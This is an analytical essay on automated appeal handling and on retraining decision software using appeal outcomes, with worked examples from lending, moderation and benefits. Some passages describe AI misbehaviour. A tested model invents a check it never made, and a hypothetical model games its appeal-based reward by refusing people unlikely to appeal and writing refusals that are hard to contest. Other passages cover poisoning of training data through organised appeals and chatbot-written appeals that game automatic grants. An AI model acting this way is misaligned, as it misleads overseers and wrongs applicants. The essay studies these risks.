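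Choosing appeals by importance can also leave out serious cases. Until a pilot in 2026, users could appeal to Meta's Oversight Board only about decisions on particular posts, though losing a whole account usually does more harm. When the board did examine a ban, it had "due process concerns", Bell (2026) reported in June in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

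A lender or benefits agency could set aside a few reviews for cases whose answers would settle many others. It would still need a normal queue for all other appeals.

### What software can do before anyone decides

Software can do the work on an appeal that involves no judgment about who is right, with little risk. It can check whether the appeal names a decision and includes the necessary documents. People who report posts to Automattic, the company behind Tumblr, sometimes file an "appeal" that is really a new report, which the company classes as invalid. Software can redirect these people at once, as long as they can object if it has misclassified their appeal.

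Software can also group appeals that have the same cause, so that a reviewer decides the common question once. The decision-maker's records, such as a list of every account that one rule closed on the same afternoon, are better evidence of a shared cause than similar wording, which proved a poor guide for the credit bureaus.

Using a machine to gather evidence takes more care. A program that finds the payment reference in a bank statement saves the loan officer time, and she can check the result in seconds. A summary of a 40-page letter is riskier, because she won't notice an argument it leaves out. Each point in the summary should link to the original page, and reviewers should sometimes read the whole letter to see what the summary missed.

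### May a machine grant but not refuse?

Many people would accept a rule that lets software grant an appeal but leaves every refusal to a human. A person who gets her money back rarely minds that no official read her letter. (The Digital Services Act is stricter on paper, since its ban on deciding complaints by automated means alone makes no exception for successful ones.)

At the company with 220,000 appeals, reviewers can handle 19,500, and they correct about 2,400 errors if they pick at random. Suppose the company applies the rule, using software that confidently recognises 40% of the 30,000 sound appeals and mistakenly grants 1% of the 190,000 unsound ones. The software immediately corrects 12,000 errors and wrongly reverses 1,900 decisions. The reviewers then correct about 1,500 more errors, for a total of about 13,500.

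The benefit depends on how much harm a mistaken grant does. With the earlier figures, a human review costs £20, and reviewers overturn 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. If *q* is now the chance that this particular decision was wrong, an automatic grant is better than a human review when

0.1*qV* + 20 > 0.95(1 − *q*)*H*.

The left side is the value of the errors a reviewer would miss, plus the cost of the review. The right side is the harm the reviewer would prevent. If a correction is worth £100 and a mistaken reversal does £100 of harm, software should grant the appeal when the chance that the original decision was wrong is above 71%. The threshold rises to almost 99% for a loan where a correction is worth £500 and lending to the wrong person loses £5,000. Human review is never worth the £20 for a holiday photo that is worth £5 to its owner and would do £1 of harm if it did break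 a rule. The platform should restore the photo whenever the chance of error is above 17%.

On these grounds, SHEIN and Google Shopping could probably restore most contested listings automatically, except those for dangerous goods, since they already reverse more than nine in ten contested removals. But with an overturn rate that high, they should first fix the software that removes the listings.

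People will try to game such a rule. Because the software never refuses, a failed attempt carries no penalty. If each rewording of a scammer's appeal had an independent 1% chance of success, 70 attempts would give him an even chance of getting his account back, and a chatbot can write 70 versions in minutes. Successful scammers would also share their wording. If the rate of mistaken grants rose from 1% to 10%, the company would wrongly reverse 19,000 decisions instead of 1,900.

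Allowing one automated attempt per decision removes most of the benefit of rewording an appeal. Basing grants on evidence the appellant can't write, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment, also helps. A platform can make the grant provisional, restoring an account but holding back withdrawals for a week while staff check a random sample. None of this works well for a loan, because the borrower already has the money.

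The rule has another weakness, even if nobody cheats. After the automatic grants, 206,100 appeals remain, and the reviewers still reach only 19,500. About nine in ten of the remaining appeals get no answer, including about 16,300 with a sound case. The software hasn't refused these appeals, but leaving them unanswered is a refusal in practice. The rule therefore protects people only if it comes with a deadline for human review and the decision-maker has enough reviewers to meet it.

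### A test on marketplace sellers

Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested a language model on appeals from online sellers whose accounts a marketplace had blocked. Two of the three researchers work at Amazon. A human reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a more senior one then reconsidered it. The model had to predict the senior reviewer's decision.

Du and her colleagues noticed that senior reviewers often reach a different answer because they check more rather than reason better. A senior reviewer might look up a supplier in a registry when the first reviewer had only read the invoice. A model given only the first reviewer's file tends to make up the missing check and write that the invoice "appears authentic".

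To work around this, their system finds up to five similar past cases and lists the checks that settled them. It then searches the new file for evidence that would support each check. If evidence for an essential check is missing, the system requests more information, such as the original purchase invoice, instead of guessing.

On past cases, the model alone agreed with the senior reviewer 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model could ask for information, and to 95.8% when it also had structured past cases. These percentages match 17, 21 and 23 cases out of 24, so adding the structured cases probably improved the result by just two cases. Giving the model past cases as plain text made it worse.

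The live trial is more informative. From January 2026, the system processed 136 appeals in about four weeks and agreed with the senior reviewer on 132, or 97.1% (the paper elsewhere gives 96.3%). It approved none of the 88 sellers whom the reviewer kept blocked, but zero errors in 88 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. At that rate, the system would wrongly grant about 5,700 of the company's 190,000 unsound appeals.

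Du and colleagues describe the four disagreements as cases where the system correctly recognised that it lacked information. That fits three of them, in which the system asked for more information and the human refused the appeal. Their table implies that in the fourth, the system would have refused a seller whom the human reinstated. One in 48 is a low rate, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 11%. The result supports automatic grants with spot checks more strongly than automatic refusals.

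The system could do worse elsewhere for several reasons. It was judged by its agreement with senior reviewers, who can be wrong, and if they could see its answer, some of them may have followed it. The trial also didn't test whether sellers would forge documents once they knew which ones lead to approval. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025, so a current one would probably read the files better. But humans settled some of the cases by checking warehouse shelves, which no model can do.

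In the study, cases in which the senior reviewer overturned the rejection also involved 144% more checks than the others. An office that reviews quick cases first and estimates the chance of error badly will therefore delay many of the appeals most likely to succeed.

### Does a human read the appeal at all?

YouTube says that people review its appeals, but many of its users don't believe it. In November 2025 its support account told a creator who had been waiting since 1 October that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time", according to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*. That month, other creators said their appeals were rejected within minutes. YouTube replied that it had checked hundreds of the disputed cases by hand and upheld most of the terminations, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

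A fast refusal could still have come from a person, since a reviewer who sees that a channel shares its bank details with 30 banned ones needs only a minute. But nobody can watch a channel's videos in that time, so a quick refusal for "spam" was at best a check of the account's data. YouTube's recheck doesn't settle how the appeals were reviewed, because the company was reviewing itself and chose which cases to count. A regulator could find out with little effort by asking for the logs of a few hundred random appeals, showing when a person opened each file and what they looked at.

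If an appeal form doesn't let users explain their side, a human reviewer sees the same post as the software did and has little reason to reach a different answer. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram don't appear to let people explain their appeal or attach evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. The Oversight Board's report says that Meta did start letting users add context when they contest a removal for hate speech, but that is only one kind of appeal.

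### Do reviewers correct the machine or follow it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) survey the research in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. A 2012 review of 74 papers, from fields such as aviation and healthcare, found the effect fairly robust.

Experiments with officials have given less clear results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in total. Participants decided which teachers' contracts to renew, using a written evaluation and a numerical forecast of each teacher's performance. Some read that an algorithm had made the forecast, and others that a person had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the person in any of the experiments. Civil servants in the third were less likely to follow the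 algorithm, perhaps because a scandal over a childcare benefits algorithm had just been in the news.

But in the second experiment, participants followed a low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan name. If reviewers of appeals behave the same way, they will correct the software's mistakes about some people but confirm them about others. An average overturn rate would not show this, so decision-makers should compare rates between groups.

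Like appeal reviewers, radiologists may judge a file while looking at a computer's verdict on it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. An appeals office should worry most about cases where the suggestion is wrong, because it exists to catch those errors.

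Kazim and Tomlinson report that people rely more on a computer when several tasks compete for their attention or when its answer is hard to check, and they may do so even if they don't trust it. Too little work can have the same effect, because attention drifts. People check more closely when the stakes are high. Seeing the computer make mistakes reduces their trust, but an explanation of why it sometimes errs can restore too much of that trust.

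Much less is known about the effect of targets for reviewers. The marketplace study suggests how they could do harm, because successful appeals took more than twice as many checks as other appeals. A reviewer with a quota of 40 files a day will be tempted to skip the registry lookup, and without it the original decision will look right.

Automatic grants can also make the human reviewer's job harder. In the example, about one in seven appeals was sound before the software granted the obvious ones, and one in eleven afterwards. People miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search images for tools, they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading appeals is a different task, but a reviewer who has refused 20 in a row probably reads the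 next one less carefully.

One safeguard is to hide the software's decision and the appeal's predicted chance of success until the reviewer has read the evidence and noted a provisional answer. This matters most for the randomly selected reviews. If a reviewer sees "probably unfounded" and goes along with it, the result will seem to confirm the prediction, however bad it is. The office can also mix in old files that it knows were wrongly decided. If reviewers catch 90 out of 100 of these errors when the software's decision is hidden but only 60 when it is visible, showing the decision first makes them miss a third of the errors they would otherwise correct.

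## Can appeal outcomes be used to retrain the system?

When a reviewer overturns a decision, the decision-maker can also change the software so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. The decision-maker can fix one rule, move a threshold, add reversed cases to the training data, or reward a model for decisions that survive appeal. Each option is riskier than the one before, because it relies more on appealed decisions being typical of all decisions.

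### From one faulty rule to a self-adjusting model

If the marketplace's software mistakes kitchen knives for weapons, an engineer can find the faulty rule, correct it and rerun it on old listings. One valid appeal is enough to prompt this, because the engineer can confirm the fault directly without knowing how many sellers it affected.

Somebody still has to trace the overturned decisions to their cause. Meta keeps "banks" of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software automatically removes other copies. One bank wrongly contained a cartoon of violence by Colombian police. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed against the removals and 98% of them won. The cartoon nevertheless stayed in the bank until the board took up the case, by which time reviewers had corrected the same mistake about 210 times.

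The Oversight Board told Meta to recheck images that often lead to successful appeals. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (last updated in June 2023), described automated alerts for spikes in appeals. Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of images after a few successful appeals so that staff can check them. For some image banks, staff identify heavily appealed images within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks and gave no figures on how many wrongful removals these tools prevent.

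Moving a threshold requires more evidence. Suppose software removes every post that it scores above 80 out of 100 for hate speech. Reviewers overturn 60% of contested removals with scores between 80 and 85, but only 5% of those above 95. The platform might raise the threshold to 85, but most removals between 80 and 85 may be correct if only wronged users appealed. Authors won't report their own hateful posts, so the platform also needs complaints from other users, or a random audit, to see what the higher threshold lets through.

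Adding reversed cases to the training data can make the software learn the wrong rule, even when every reversal is right. The woman with the stale debt won her appeal because she sent proof of repayment, but her original file still lists the debt as unpaid. If the lender adds that file to the training data with the new answer, "approve", the software learns that unpaid debts matter less. The lender should correct the file first. This problem is probably common, because reviewers often reverse a decision after an extra check, as Du and colleagues found with marketplace sellers.

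The riskiest use is to reward a model automatically whenever its decision survives appeal. A refusal that nobody contests counts as surviving, however wrong it is. The model can therefore raise its score by refusing people who rarely appeal. If it also writes the refusal letters, it can raise its score by making the refusals harder to contest.

### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses graduates and non-graduates equally often. Suppose also that only people who were wrongly refused appeal, that graduates among them are eight times as likely to appeal as non-graduates, and that reviewers never make a mistake.

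| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wronged people who appeal | 40% | 5% |
| Reversals | 400 | 50 |
| **Refusals that seem wrong, judging by reversals** | **4%** | **0.5%** |
| Refusals that nobody appealed | 9,600 | 9,950 |
| Wrong refusals among them | 600 | 950 |
| **Errors found in a random audit of 500** | **about 31** | **about 48** |
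| **Estimated wrong refusals, using both sources** | **about 10%** | **about 10%** |

If the lender retrains its software on these reversals and treats all other refusals as correct, the software gets 400 examples of graduates it should have accepted and only 50 of non-graduates. If the new version avoids only the kinds of mistake it has examples of, it will wrongly refuse 600 graduates and 950 non-graduates the next year. The two groups started out equal, so retraining created this gap even though the reviews were perfectly accurate.

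Rewarding the model directly has the same effect. If it loses 100 points for each reversal, it loses an average of 40 points for wrongly refusing a graduate and five for wrongly refusing a non-graduate.

Scaling up the results from the audit of uncontested refusals gives about 595 missed errors among graduates and 955 among non-graduates. Adding the 400 and 50 reversals brings both totals back to about 1,000. Each total could be off by 200 or so by chance, but that is accurate enough to show that the two groups' errors don't differ eightfold, as their reversals do. At £20 a review, the two audits would cost £20,000.

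### Weighting by the chance of appeal

Statisticians often correct for uneven samples by weighting. If a wrongly refused graduate has a 40% chance of appealing, each graduate's reversal represents 1/0.4 = 2.5 wrong refusals. If a non-graduate has a 5% chance, each reversal represents 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted totals are 400 × 2.5 for graduates and 50 × 20 for non-graduates, or 1,000 wrong refusals in each group.

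The 40% and the 5% are hard to find. In the notation used earlier, *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong and *w* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal. When only wronged people appeal, the lender sees the product *ew*, which is 4% for graduates. That could mean that 10% of refusals are wrong and 40% of wronged people appeal, or that 5% are wrong and 80% appeal. The lender can't tell which from more appeals data. If the lender mistakenly used the overall appeal rate of 4% as the chance that a wronged person appeals, each reversal would count 25 times and every graduate's refusal would seem wrong.

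Large weights also magnify random variation. If there happened to be 36 non-graduate reversals instead of 50, the weighted estimate would drop from 1,000 to 720. Weighting can't correct for a group that never appeals, because it has no reversals to weight.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what reports of harm alone can still reveal. They compare a group's share of reports with its share of the population. Suppose the first is 1.75 times the second, and the group's members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report harm when they suffer it. The group then suffers harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. In mortgage and vaccine data, their method identified groups known to suffer more harm, using comparatively few reports.

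The result depends on that limit of 1.25. The graduates in the example make up half of refusals but 89% of reversals, a ratio of about 1.78. The whole difference arises because wronged graduates are 1.78 times as likely to appeal as the average wronged person. Anyone who assumed the 1.25 limit would mistakenly conclude that the lender wrongly refuses graduates at least 42% more often than average. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from reports alone how readily each group reports.

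In the example, an audit lets the lender estimate the missing number, the share of wronged graduates who appeal, at about 40%. The lender can then use the 400 reversals to study details too rare to appear among the 31 audited errors.

### Refused borrowers never get the chance to repay

Lenders had this problem long before anyone proposed training software on appeals. If a lender grants a loan it should have refused, it finds out when the borrower defaults. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it finds out only if that person appeals, and perhaps not even then.

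Mistaken pessimism can therefore last much longer than mistaken optimism. Suppose a lender accepts groups with a default rate below 10%. It lends to 50 freelancers, and by bad luck eight of them default, although their long-run rate is 8%. It stops lending to freelancers, so it never gets the data that would correct its estimate. It also lends to 50 shopkeepers, of whom only one defaults, although their long-run rate is 14%. The lender will correct this mistake because it keeps lending to shopkeepers, and about 28 of the next 200 will default.

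Computer scientists call this problem "selective labels", because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. A court learns whether a released defendant comes back for trial, but not whether a jailed one would have. The same article reports that testing lending software only on approved applicants systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

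Retraining can make the problem worse, because each version determines which outcomes are available to train the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a single round of training only on accepted people can, in the worst case, produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

Lenders have tried for decades to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, a technique called reject inference. Most studies test it on accepted borrowers, even though it is meant to predict the behavior of refused applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used much better data, a set of loans that the lender Monedo had approved at random. Three of the five researchers worked at Monedo at the time. They compared nine ways of correcting for the missing outcomes, and only four ranked better overall than ignoring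 refused applicants.

They also measured what share of loans would go bad if the lender accepted the safest-looking 20 to 40% of applicants. It was 23.9% when the software ignored refused applicants and 22.1% with the best method, which guesses the outcomes of selected refused applicants and adds them to the training data. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter did worst, at 31.4%. Anyone who retrains a system on appeals makes a similar assumption if they treat every uncontested refusal as correct.

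Correcting the testing helped more than correcting the training. In one simulation, testing a model only on accepted applicants gave an estimated bad-loan rate of 1.4%, but the true rate was about 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that the real lender would raise its profits by about 8% by using better tests to choose how many applicants to accept.

Other work explains why the gains from guessing are modest. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to the American lender LendingClub, which accepted 53,367 of them. Nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below 660 and none of those got a loan, so no reweighting of accepted borrowers can show how they would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank and concludes that the data can't identify the bias that reject inference is meant to correct.

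That paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the cases a model is meant to find that it actually finds. In the German data, for example, only 169 of the bank's 4,000 borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right 96% of the time but have zero recall.

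In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tried five ways of handling the missing outcomes in Pennsylvania bail records. All five rest on assumptions that nobody can verify, and the choice of method sometimes affected predictions more than the choice of model did.

A successful appeal helps a little with retraining, because the lender can then see whether an applicant it had refused repays the loan. But the reviewer approved that applicant because of information the software hadn't used. Unless the lender records that information, the applicant's repayment is weak evidence about others with the same file.

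### Random audits of refusals

A lender could get the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that few lenders do this because the sample has to include high-risk people. Suppose a lender lends €1,000 each to 500 of these applicants, 30% default and each default costs €700. The lender loses €105,000 before interest, and 150 people end up with a debt they can't pay. Smaller loans to people just below the cut-off would do less damage, but the lender would learn nothing about anyone further down.

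An audit of benefit refusals is easier, because an investigator can usually find out whether someone was entitled to the money without paying it first. The United States has run one for unemployment insurance since 2001. According to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), investigators check at least 150 randomly chosen denials of each of three types in every state each year. They interview people again and collect new evidence instead of just rereading the file.

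| Reason for the denial | Wrong denials, 2023 | Wrong denials that normal procedures couldn't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 11.3% | 45% |
| How the job ended | 11.1% | 21% |
| Other, such as not looking for work | 12.9% | 38% |

(The figures don't separate denials by staff from those by software.)

The interviews matter because of the cases in the last column, where the agency followed its procedures and still couldn't have found the mistake, for instance because an employer had reported the wrong wages. A model trained only on reviews of the original file would probably repeat many of these mistakes.

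Audit results also differ enough between states to be useful. An audit of 146 cases found that Georgia wrongly denied 35% of the people it turned down for too little past work or pay, though the true rate could be about eight percentage points higher or lower. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of all errors in these denials, so the state can start with those records. An audit of that size can find a large problem in one state but can't compare many small groups within it.

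The audit can also show how many errors get corrected without it. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out wrong denials that the agency had already corrected or claimants had overturned on appeal. Agencies themselves had resolved only 13% of the wrong denials about past work or pay and 2% of those about how a job ended. Those figures are probably low because the audit comes soon after the denial. The department wants investigators to finish most cases within 90 days, and some appeals take longer.

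### A reversal count as an alarm

Reversals can prove that a system is worse than its owner promised, but they can't measure how good it is. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, develops this idea without using results from the company's own data. If reviewers judge the same evidence by the same standard, each genuine reversal is one wrongful removal, so the total number of wrongful removals must be at least the number of reversals. This holds no matter who appeals, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only raise the total.

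In their example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals are wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. The platform can notice the problem before all the appeals are in, because the number of reversals passes 30,000, or 3% of removals, when about 64% of the reversals have arrived.

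The alarm protects some people better than others. If the lender in the earlier example had promised that at most 3% of refusals would be wrong, the graduates' 400 reversals would set it off but the non-graduates' 50 wouldn't, even though the lender treats both groups equally badly.

Discouraging appeals also hides errors. Suppose the lender makes its appeal form so tedious that only 5% of wronged graduates appeal. Reversals fall from 400 to 50, which looks like an improvement of almost 90%, but uncorrected errors rise from 600 to 950. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that a falling reversal count always needs an explanation and is never in itself an improvement.

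They also point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their moderation software but doesn't define accuracy. A platform may define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, and can then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The act also doesn't require platforms to promise a target in advance, so there is often no claim that a count of reversals could disprove.

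### When the labels are wrong

Reviewers make mistakes, and a flood of weak appeals makes those mistakes a larger share of the training data. In the earlier example, reviewers overturn 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. When appealing takes effort, 475 of the 9,475 reversals are mistaken, or 5%. When appealing is easy and the company reviews every appeal, 9,500 of 36,500 are mistaken, or 26%. The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, about a quarter of the cases labelled "the software was wrong" are mislabelled.

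A platform may restore a post out of goodwill or because its policy has changed, rather than on the merits of the appeal. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use trends in the decisions of outside dispute bodies to adjust thresholds and retrain moderators. But in cases where the settlement body User Rights expected a platform to supply the restricted content, 66% of its decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. Software trained on those decisions would learn to treat almost any contested post as acceptable.

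Organised groups can also plant wrong labels on purpose. Suppose a scam network posts 2,000 similar adverts, the software removes them all, and the network appeals every removal. Reviewers mistakenly restore 5%, or 100 adverts. Honest sellers of similar goods win 20 appeals in the same period. If the platform retrains on the reversals, five out of six new examples of an acceptable advert come from scammers, and the next version will let more of their adverts through. The network can do this without knowing how the software works, provided it can file many appeals with little effort, which AI makes possible.

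Past mistakes can spread even without retraining, because some systems show a language model similar old cases and people's decisions on them before it decides a new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 borderline requests, such as refund and warranty claims, each shown with three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. In one case, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The model approved the refund in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked as denials, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approvals.

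A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39 points to 22. Larger models were less influenced by the recorded decisions, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no tendency to follow them. But the facts of the old cases affected these models too. When the researchers removed the decisions, cases that clearly deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models 13 to 41 points less likely to approve the new request. Having only ten minutes of hot water seems a minor complaint next to a cancelled stay. Successful appeals tend to be strong, so a library of them could make a model harsher towards the next reasonable appeal. Yao and colleagues chose requests that were close calls, so the effect should be smaller for clear-cut ones.

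### Protecting the training data

A second review removes many wrong labels. If the company with 36,500 reversals had a second person judge each one without seeing the first reviewer's answer, and kept only those where both agreed, about 24,300 sound reversals and 475 mistaken ones would remain. The share of mistakes would fall from 26% to 2%, at an extra cost of £730,000. The company could save most of that by reviewing only a sample and training on it. These figures assume that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but if they misread a policy in the same way, they will approve the same wrong labels.

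Limiting how many training examples each source can supply works well against the scam network. If the platform recognises the 2,000 adverts as one source and accepts at most five examples from it, honest sellers supply 20 of the 25 new examples instead of 20 of 120. The limit also stops one busy representative from skewing the software towards its own clients. It should apply only to the training data, so that every seller still gets her own listing back.

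Waiting before retraining helps because later events can show whether a reviewer was right. If someone uses a restored account for fraud a month later, the reversal was probably a mistake, and a borrower who won her appeal will either repay or default. Waiting also gives slower appellants time to complain and the platform time to notice that 2,000 appeals came from one network. A decision-maker should still use new reversals immediately as a warning, and it can suspend a faulty rule the same day.

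The last safeguard is an audit sample that engineers never use for training. Before a new version replaces the old one, the decision-maker runs both on that sample and compares their wrong refusals and wrong approvals in each group. In the lender example, this would show that the retrained software had improved much more for graduates than for non-graduates. The decision-maker needs to replace the sample regularly, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test will eventually fit it to that test.

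### Little evidence from live systems

No platform, lender or agency seems to have published a controlled measurement of how retraining on appeals affects its error rate. Meta has described tools but not their results, and the research on lenders is about missing repayment data rather than appeals.

The nearest evidence concerns feedback to organisations, and it isn't encouraging. The unemployment audit is meant to "identify system-wide problems, so that when corrected, future errors can be prevented", yet the national error rates O'Rourke reports have mostly stayed between 10 and 15% since 2011. The rates might have been higher without the audit, but we can't tell because every state has one.

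A study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals avoids that weakness. The board randomly selected 5 to 10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality check before release. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Ames and colleagues found in 2019 that the check had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. People wrote those decisions, and they may have been slower to change than software would be. A platform could run a similar test on its moderation software by retraining on appeals in a randomly chosen half of its markets and auditing removals in all of them.
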